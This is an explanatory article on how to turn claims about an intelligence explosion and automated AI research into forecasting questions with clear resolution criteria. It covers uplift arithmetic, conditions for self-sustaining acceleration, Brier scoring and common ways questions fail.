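# Turning intelligence explosion claims into resolvable forecasting questions

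## What the claims say and what a forecasting question needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of ordinary progress take months or less. Researchers disagree about whether one is coming, and much of the disagreement is hard to settle because people on both sides often don't specify what they expect to see or by when. A forecasting question requires these details. It has a deadline, written criteria and a named way of settling the answer, and the forecaster replies with a probability.

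The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument also assumes that each round of design yields enough improvement to make the next one possible, which does not follow from the definition.

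Good also made a dated forecast, which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. He gave no separate date or rate of progress for the explosion itself, so nobody can mark that part right or wrong in the same way.

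### Four claims that often run together

Recent definitions tend to pack several claims into one phrase. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They gave the researchers a definition in which AI develops more advanced AI, which develops still better AI faster than before; capabilities grow exponentially; and past some point the process no longer needs people. A researcher could accept the first part of that definition and reject the last, and roughly this happened. The interviewees agreed that recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI, which then improves it further) is possible, and they expected coding assistants to turn gradually into autonomous developers of AI. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth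 than company researchers. The sample is small and self-selected, with 25 of the 182 people invited taking part, so it is better evidence of where opinions split than of how many people hold each one.

The best-supported claim is that AI is automating AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan et al., September 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic, whose AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision as of August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Definitions of automation vary widely, though. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University think tank, applies the term to any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research, which can include coding assistants. A much stricter definition, which Field and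 colleagues credit to the researcher Daniel Eth, requires AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at the leading companies, and Anthropic's 26% falls well short of that.

A separate claim is that automation speeds up AI progress as a whole. This does not follow from automation alone, because the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how fast the whole can go, a rule known in computer science as Amdahl's law. If AI did 80% of research work instantly and people took as long as ever over the remaining 20%, research would run only five times faster, however good the AI became at its share. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. In that case progress might be very fast while people stay central to it, so a forecaster could expect a large speed-up and still bet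 against full automation.

Even a large speed-up might happen only once. For it to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must make further improvement faster. The workshop produced two scenarios for what could happen. In one, AI's boost to research productivity starts at perhaps 20% and climbs to ten times, a hundred times and a thousand times as AI takes over more of the work. In the other, AI also takes over more of the work, but research yields too little relative to its inputs, and capabilities level off early. The scenarios differ in whether gains in capability outpace the growing difficulty of finding the next one, a balance that growth equations can express.

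The last claim is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every domain, follows quickly. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates the speed of an explosion driven by better algorithms and data, without counting any growth in computing power. It gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten years into less than one. Someone who accepts these estimates still has to judge whether three or ten years of progress is enough to reach superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the broader argument that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. That includes progress in medicine, materials and industry, and some participants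 in the Georgetown workshop doubted that faster progress in AI would carry over to these fields without delay. An AI system that excels at AI research might still need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before it achieved much in a chemistry laboratory.

Toner and colleagues doubt that more data on automation would settle the disagreement, because both camps can explain away contrary evidence. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People expecting slow progress saw this as evidence of limited general intelligence, while people expecting fast progress blamed the software tools around the model, which they thought would soon be fixed. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the same habits in political debate. Forecasters whose predictions look wrong claim that the event almost happened, or that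 it will happen eventually. They can also protect themselves by saying only that something "might happen", which can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9.

### The parts of a question

Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* uses a political example to show how to make a vague question resolvable. "Will Congress do a good job?" has no answer that everyone must accept. Asking whether its approval rating will exceed 40% on 1 December 2026 adds a number and a date. But polls differ, so the better version names one tracker and uses its first update after that date.

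The Anthropic figure can serve as an example from AI. Take the question "Will Anthropic report before 1 July 2027 that AI completes at least half of its AI research with only high-level supervision?" Its parts might look like this:

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Event | Anthropic publishes a figure of 50% or more |
| Deadline | Publication before 1 July 2027, Coordinated Universal Time |
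| Criteria | The figure covers all internal AI research and development and uses the same definition of supervision as the August 2026 figure; remarks by individual employees do not count; if Anthropic publishes no such figure, the answer is No |
| Source | Anthropic's published reports, or an outside auditor's report that reproduces the figure |
| Resolver | A named person with no stake in the answer |

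The resolver is the person, panel, dataset or program that applies the criteria. Because of the rule about missing figures, forecasters must estimate the chance that Anthropic stops publishing as well as the pace of automation.

Metaculus, a large forecasting website, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also suffers, because it averages answers to two different questions. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* therefore advises that the title match the conditions, because many people will forecast based on the title. Metaculus' *Question Template* has slots for a primary and a secondary source, and a change log for later edits.

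When a question fails, Metaculus administrators resolve it as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or as Annulled if the facts are clear but have overturned an assumption behind the question. Nobody receives a score in either case. A question can also ask for a date or a quantity instead of a yes or no, and the forecaster then spreads probability over a range of values.

The clairvoyance test, also called the clarity test, is a quick check on any draft question. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set it out in a 1988 article, *Decision Analysis*. A question passes if a person who could see all future newspapers, instrument readings and other measurable facts, but had no power of judgment, could answer it without asking what any word means.

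*Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" covered, so an arbiter had to refine the terms before anyone could settle the bet.

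"Will AI do half of Anthropic's research by July 2027?" fails too. The clairvoyant would ask whether "half" refers to hours, tasks or the value of the results, and whether an experiment counts if a person chose it and AI ran it. The version in the table is much better because the clairvoyant mostly has to look for a published number. It would still need to spell out the August 2026 definition of supervision in full, in case Anthropic changes it.

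### Scoring a probability

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the probability into a grade. The usual one is the Brier score, from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasts. In the common form, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

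Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

N is the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) puts the score for always answering 50% at 0.5 because it uses Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so doubles every score on a yes-or-no question.

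Suppose one forecaster gives the Anthropic question 70% and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, the first scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not, they score 0.49 and 0.36. If 70% was the right probability, the first forecaster still has a 30% chance of getting the worse score on this question. Over many similar questions, though, the first would average 0.21 and the second 0.22, while a forecaster who exaggerated by claiming certainty would average 0.30. The rule's main virtue is that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe.

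The two averages differ by only 0.01, while the scores on any single question differ by 0.07 or 0.13. With these numbers, it takes about 340 independent questions for the gap between the averages to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that judging forecasters takes many diverse and difficult questions, each accurately resolved. They built a system of language models to write and resolve such questions because doing it by hand is laborious. Questions about an intelligence explosion are few, and many depend on the same trend in AI capabilities, so a good score on a handful of them is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

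### Platforms and yardsticks

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast. Manifold is a play-money prediction market whose users write their own questions and usually resolve them too. *How to write forecasting questions*, by a Manifold user who had written nearly two hundred questions, gives a template that spells out when the market resolves yes, no or not applicable. Writing out the "no" case as well as the "yes" case tends to expose outcomes that fit neither.

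The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting methods and surveys experts and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments). AI Digest publishes interactive explainers on AI and runs public surveys in which people forecast benchmark scores and other measures of AI progress.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare one AI model with another. Benchmarks are convenient sources for forecasting questions because their results are numerical and reproducible. Their main weakness, as Toner and colleagues note, is that they do not reflect real working conditions. They rarely include messy tasks, which have vague instructions or results that are hard to judge.

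A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by comparing how long people need for each task with how often the model succeeds. A horizon of two hours at 50% means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need far more or less time.

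The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, adjusting for how hard each benchmark is. A single benchmark stops measuring progress once the best models score near 100%, which is a common problem in long-running questions. An index helps because it can include harder tests. However, the ECI's units are arbitrary, so a ten-point rise is hard to interpret without comparing it with past rises.

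### Rigour against relevance

Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting questions. A question about a benchmark score in June 2027 is easy to settle, but few people outside the field care about the answer. Whether AI progress will become self-sustaining matters much more, and people could argue about it for years after the fact. Rigorous answers to the most important questions may take decades to arrive, by which time it could be too late to act on them. Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio that combines easily resolved questions only loosely tied to the outcome of interest with plainly relevant ones that are hard to resolve.

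Forecasters have built their track records almost entirely on questions at the rigorous end. The best-known evidence comes from a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011. The winning team's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, according to Tetlock and colleagues. Each year the team moved the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite groups. In the second year, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat all the rival research programmes and the accuracy goals that the agency had set for the fourth year. But most of the questions looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team with Barbara Mellers, told a class recorded by Edge (2015)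 that about five years out it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance. That is a reason to be cautious about anyone's probability of superintelligence in the 2030s.

One way to ease the trade-off is to ask short-range questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-range one. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with made-up probabilities. If AI passes a certain score on a programming benchmark by 2030, forecasters give a 45% chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045; if it does not, they give 10%. The benchmark question is therefore worth asking. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series would resolve just as cleanly, but either answer would leave the growth forecast at 15%. To compare questions, they divide the gap between the two average forecasts by the spread of forecasts under each answer. A question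 scores well if its answer changes forecasts a lot and leaves forecasters closer to agreement.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, tried a related approach on risks from AI. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew out 75 questions whose answers would significantly shift the interviewees' views. This measures what people expect to find informative. Nobody can check whether the answers track the long-run outcome until that outcome occurs.

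Even the short-range questions about an intelligence explosion may resolve late. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems most capable of research for internal use. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen inside a company with few outward signs until the resulting systems start to operate in the world. A question that relies on public releases could then stay at "No" for months after the true answer had become "Yes".

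## Choosing which quantity to ask about

A claim that AI is speeding up AI research can refer to at least six different quantities. They form a causal chain:

AI capability → share of research automated → labour uplift → speed of software progress → acceleration factor → self-sustaining acceleration

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. Software progress means better algorithms, training methods and data, which let a company get more capability from the same chips. The acceleration factor is the current speed of overall AI progress, including progress from more chips, divided by its speed in a stated earlier period. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster without more staff, chips or other outside input.

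Speeding up one part of AI research tends to speed up overall AI progress by less. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up of engineering work at 1.6 times and that of AI progress at 1.15 to 1.2 times. The second figure is smaller because engineering is just part of what researchers do, researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and software is only one source of AI progress. A question about "the speed-up from AI" could refer to either figure.

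### From capability to labour uplift

AI can score well on tests without being put to work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still keep people in those jobs because adoption is slow or regulators require it. Capability also varies by task. The paper notes that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems.

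Automating a large share of the work need not produce a large uplift either. METR (2026) turns code output into research output with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent coding. If β is one half and AI multiplies code output by eight while nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The formula lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments. If every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, Amdahl's law applies and the factor is only 1.8. An eightfold rise in code output is realistic, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's own eightfold rise in lines per engineer as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

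The word "uplift" causes trouble of its own. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several meanings:

- **Serial acceleration.** An uplift of 4 means the company would be indifferent between its AI tools and having all its staff think, talk and work four times faster without them.
- **Parallel acceleration.** Here the comparison is with four times as many staff. This is worth much less, since a team of four rarely does four times the work of one person.
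- **Acceleration of current work.** This asks how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. The answer can be high because people use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.
- **Fraction of work done by AI.** Even at 90%, the serial acceleration can be far below ten.

The article responded to a survey of Anthropic staff, which put the productivity uplift from the company's model Claude Mythos Preview at about 4. Anthropic did not publish the survey question. Redwood Research guessed that the serial acceleration was closer to 1.55, so a forecasting question about "an uplift of at least 3" could have resolved either way depending on the definition. Serial acceleration is the most useful quantity for the calculations below, but nobody can observe it directly, and a survey about it has to explain an unusual thought experiment to busy respondents.

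### How much uplift would double the pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) inferred the labour uplift that this speedup would require.

The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose software normally supplies a share s of progress, and training compute goes on growing at its old rate. Doubling the total then requires

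software speed-up = 1 + 1/s

For overall AI progress to double in speed, software progress has to become three times as fast if it supplies half of the total, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but she widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

To convert the software speed-up into a labour uplift, Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important, with software progress proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires a labour uplift of about 4 to 9 times.

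That would be enough only at the start. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further gain takes more work. Before AI made much difference, companies offset this by hiring, but the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to hold progress at double speed. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about 10 after several months of this, though it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. She notes that this is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff have informally reported. Those reports have the same weakness as the earlier survey, so the agreement is weak evidence.

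Each assumption matters to the result.

If software supplied only a third of normal progress, it would have to advance at four times its usual rate, and the labour uplift would be 16. If training compute had also begun to grow faster, software would account for less of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster compute growth was not the cause at Anthropic.

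Redwood Research prefers to model software progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and attributes two thirds of AI progress to software. Under this model, a labour uplift of 4 makes AI progress about 1.75 times faster. Doubling the pace of AI progress requires software progress to be 2.5 times faster, which takes a labour uplift of about 5.3. Redwood Research also considers labour weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and these would change the required uplift to 3.7 and 21 respectively. Anthropic's statement about Mythos implied that doubling would take an uplift of around 40. That corresponds to a labour weight of only about 0.25, unless the survey was measuring something other than serial acceleration.

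A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy them more compute rather than keep experiment compute on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that if research compute grew in proportion to the uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%, compared with METR's tentative estimate of 80%. The labour uplift required for a given acceleration also falls, because when labour and compute rise by the same factor, software progress speeds up by that factor. For example, a labour uplift of 2.5 makes software progress 2.5 times faster if compute rises with it.

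Spending data cannot yet settle whether Cotra's assumption holds. The assumption is compatible with rapid growth, but it would fail if research compute began growing faster than before. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes the cost of serving customers.

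The uplift needed depends on how fast returns to research diminish. If AI opened up new lines of research quickly enough, ideas would stay as easy to find as before, and an uplift of 4 to 9 would still be enough. If the easy gains run out sooner than Cotra expects, an uplift of 10 is too low.

A question about labour uplift therefore cannot replace a question about the acceleration factor unless it fixes all of these. An uplift of 5 would more than double the rate of progress under some of the numbers above and raise it by less than half under others.

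The same arithmetic applies to full automation. Forethought estimates that deploying AI able to do all AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It also assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress. If training compute keeps growing as before, the median estimate gives an overall acceleration factor of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 = 4.5. Someone certain of full automation in 2028 could therefore still reasonably bet against a tenfold acceleration that year.

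### When acceleration sustains itself

Whether the initial burst then builds or fades depends on what Forethought calls r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input (all the research work done so far).

Suppose that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips stays fixed, and that software twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. By the definition of r, one software doubling requires cumulative input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI is now working twice as fast, so the time grows by only half that factor:

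time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | About 20 months |
| 1 | As long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 6, 12, 24, 48 | About 510 years |

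All three cases are identical for the first six months, so an observer at that point could not tell them apart. If software had previously doubled once a year, a question about whether the pace of software progress had doubled would resolve Yes in all three, including the one where progress is about to stall.

With r = 2, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 20.5 months. In reality, r would fall or the process would hit some physical limit well before then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the case where capability goes to infinity in finite time. Most people use the term for something much weaker, and a question that used the definition from the economics literature could never resolve Yes.

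Cunningham and colleagues also avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. In a later note about the paper, two of its authors at METR explain that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require growth faster than exponential, or full autonomy. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" instead and derives a condition for it from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In its most usable form the condition is

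return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, in a period of steady growth. Research effort includes experiment compute as well as human and AI labour, so this return is a broader measure than r. The other two terms cover the rest of the loop, in which better software produces more capable AI, which then adds to research effort.

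The paper estimates the first term at 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability on the ECI, where each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. On these estimates, acceleration sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research effort, which is enough to double software efficiency again.

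They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025. If Anthropic's engineers had gone from no uplift to the fourfold uplift in the Mythos survey over that range, the multiplier per point would be 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. To meet the 15% threshold, those sixteen points would have had to multiply research effort by more than nine.

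Different inputs could move the estimate in either direction. Four was probably too high, and an uplift for engineers overstates the rise in research effort as a whole. On the other hand, the gain per point seems to be increasing. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using tenfold instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. So the conclusion that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 depends on a growth rate that researchers have not settled. Cunningham and colleagues describe the calibration as very rough, and the METR note identifies the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop.

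Even if the condition holds now, it may not hold later. AI may be good at improving only some components of a training system, and some of those have low ceilings. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. The acceleration may also stay narrow, with AI improving quickly at algorithms and other tasks whose results are easy to check, while messier economic work advances at its old pace. A question that resolves on GDP would not capture this kind of acceleration.

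Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. He asks whether a small gain in AI research capability produces a larger or smaller gain in the next development cycle, and expresses the answer as a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a unit of capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The surviving fraction, χ, is the share of that gain that makes it through testing, integration and training to reach the next system. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 30% per unit, χ is 50% and σ is 10%, then R is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5, and gains amplify. If slow review and failed experiments cut χ to 25%, R falls to 0.75 and gains die away, even though the AI is just as capable.

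This formula does not include the money or effort going into research. More effort makes everything happen sooner but, in Burtsev's basic model, leaves R unchanged. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. In one of his simulations, R stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback still brings superintelligence forward from year 96 to year 74. In another, R rises above 1 for a while and falls back well before AI reaches human level, with no obvious takeoff. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts.

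In the model, R can exceed 1 for all laboratories together even if it is below 1 inside each of them, because they learn from one another. A question about a single company, such as "Has Anthropic reached self-sustaining acceleration?", could therefore correctly resolve No even while the acceleration of AI progress as a whole was self-sustaining.

Burtsev acknowledges that nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly. A forecasting question about any of them has to specify a published estimate and a method, because trends in benchmark scores can't resolve it.

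### Experiments and training time

The main objection to a rapid, self-sustaining acceleration is that research requires experiments as well as thinking. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers were asked to imagine abundant AI labour. Most named the time experiments take to run as the primary constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not bring an enormous speed-up.

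How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for compute, the subject of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Suppose the two inputs start out equally important, and labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, research output rises tenfold. If substitution is half as easy (an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1), output almost doubles, and no further increase in labour could more than double it. Cotra's conversion would then have no solution, because no increase in labour could make software progress 2.5 times faster.

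Compute can also prevent self-sustaining acceleration without being a hard limit. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.55 on labour, doubling the AI labour in a fully automated laboratory multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the return to research is 1, r is about 0.55, so each software doubling takes longer than the last. The return would have to be above 1.8 for progress to speed up.

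One reply is that better researchers waste less compute. They can choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early, test ideas on smaller models and write code that runs faster. Redwood Research thinks that labour and compute combine roughly according to the Cobb-Douglas formula, at least for increases of less than thirtyfold.

Recent history also offers some support. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about 90 times its 2023 level, according to You's figures, while Cunningham and colleagues cite total staff at leading AI companies growing only two- to threefold a year. If a shortage of compute was holding researchers back in 2023, it should have eased considerably since, and extra labour should now be worth more.

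This reply works only if a useful experiment takes about as much compute as it used to. If researchers must test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, each experiment will need more compute as those models grow, and a 90-fold increase in the compute budget may allow few additional tests. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows in this way. They also call Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate substitution between labour and compute from changes in relative prices inconclusive. Randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute would provide much better evidence, but the experiment would be expensive for a company to run.

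A related objection is that some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. If so, even a very capable automated laboratory would have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit of its ideas, and the formula for r, which assumes a fixed supply of chips, would be too optimistic.

Training time also limits how quickly gains can amplify, because an improvement cannot speed up research until a working successor incorporates it. Burtsev shows that this delay determines the pace once research is very fast. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, a gain takes at least ten months to double, however much research effort a company adds. One reply is that a company can shorten the delay. Software that is twice as efficient needs half the compute to reach a given capability, so the company could finish its training run in half the time. It would then forgo some of the capability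 that a full-length run would have produced.

According to the METR note, none of these bottlenecks is well enough established to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It would be just as hard to show that they will not limit progress. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide compute between experiments, final training runs and AI agents doing research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting of compute allocation and of the share of AI research that AI performs.

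The table gives a measurable quantity for each link, with the mistake that most often leads people to read it as evidence about another.

| Link | Measurable quantity | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | ECI score, or time horizon at a stated success rate | Assuming that companies already use AI for any research task it can do in a test |
| Share of research automated | Share of research tasks that AI completes with only high-level supervision, under a fixed definition | Treating 90% automation as a tenfold uplift |
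| Labour uplift | Serial acceleration, from a controlled trial or a survey with published wording | Using lines of code, which Anthropic itself says overstate productivity |
| Speed of software progress | Yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, compared with an earlier period | Expecting it to rise as much as labour uplift, as if experiments needed no compute |
| Acceleration factor | ECI points gained per year, divided by the rate in a named baseline period | Crediting AI with the whole increase when spending on compute has also grown |
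| Self-sustaining acceleration | Rise in research effort per ECI point, compared with the threshold in a named model | Taking fast progress as proof |

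## Writing resolution criteria and testing them

Resolution criteria have to work for someone who reads them after the event, perhaps years later, in circumstances the writer didn't foresee. Starting from the claim is safer than choosing a convenient dataset and deciding afterwards what it shows. The steps are then roughly as follows.

1. State the claim in one sentence and work out who would dispute it. If believers and sceptics expect the same observation, the question cannot tell them apart.
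2. Pick something observable that is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that sells AI forecasting tools, uses the example of whether the driverless taxi company Waymo will "expand to London". That could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these would come months apart.
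3. Name the source, and a fallback in case it stops publishing or covers only part of what the question needs. AI Digest's survey of AI progress in 2025 asked for the best score on all seven tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The organisers had to settle for a result on five of them, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.
4. Fix the threshold and the dates, after checking the current record. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe telling the survey's respondents that the best score on a cybersecurity benchmark was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The deadline belongs in the title.
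5. List odd cases and give a ruling on each. For a benchmark of software repairs, the survey counted only a model's first attempt at each problem. This excluded a reported 71.7% from OpenAI's o3, which had taken the best of five attempts.
6. Ask other people to break the wording. One can look for a way to get a Yes although the claim is false, and another for a way to get a No although it is true. FutureSearch also recommends reading forecasters' explanations. If they argue mostly about what the question means, the criteria are too loose.
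7. Revise, and compare the result with the sentence from step 1. Each repair tends to narrow the question, and after several of them it may no longer be about the original claim.

### Six ways a question can fail

The AI Forecasting Dictionary is an open-source set of conventions for interpreting AI terms, so question writers don't have to define everything from scratch. Terraform and Goldhaber present it in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, along with a database of 76 questions and a council of researchers who can rule on hard cases. The project's *Best practices for question writing* describes six failure modes.

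Some terms are ambiguous because informed people use them for different things, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is the standard example. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

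A definition can itself contain ambiguous words. One Metaculus question asks when an AI could build a programming system that writes, "from scratch", a deep-learning system for transcribing speech. Some forecasters think current coding models already qualify, because they can assemble such a system from standard parts. If "from scratch" requires a new design, the task is much harder, and only under that reading would a Yes be good evidence about recursive self-improvement.

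A question is **underspecified** when its words are clear but its criteria leave out a case that then occurs. Suppose a question resolves Yes when a journal article finds that speech recognition software makes fewer errors than people. An article might find this true of business meetings but false of most other settings.

The gap was larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). A question asking whether a model would reach 90% that year could therefore have resolved either yes or no if it didn't name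 a harness.

A question can resolve spuriously when an event satisfies its wording but not its intent. The guide gives the example of a question on whether a government will nationalise an AI lab by 2024. If the US government took over Ford for its car factories, the answer would technically be Yes, because Ford had a division researching self-driving cars. Naming the eligible companies prevents this, though the list will miss any important company founded later.

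**Trivial pathways.** Sometimes the outcome depends mostly on something other than what the question is supposed to measure. The guide's example is a question about when AI will play the video game *Angry Birds* better than any human. The question was meant to measure progress in physical reasoning, but the answer depended on whether a competent team would enter the annual competition, since few researchers were doing so.

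A possible fix appears in one question in the project's database, which asks whether a neural network will reach 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. The question resolves Yes if such a score is reported, or if a council of experts rules that a competent lab could very probably have built such a model if it had tried. The answer then doesn't depend on whether anyone is interested in the exam, but it may rest on expert judgment about a hypothetical instead of a measurement.

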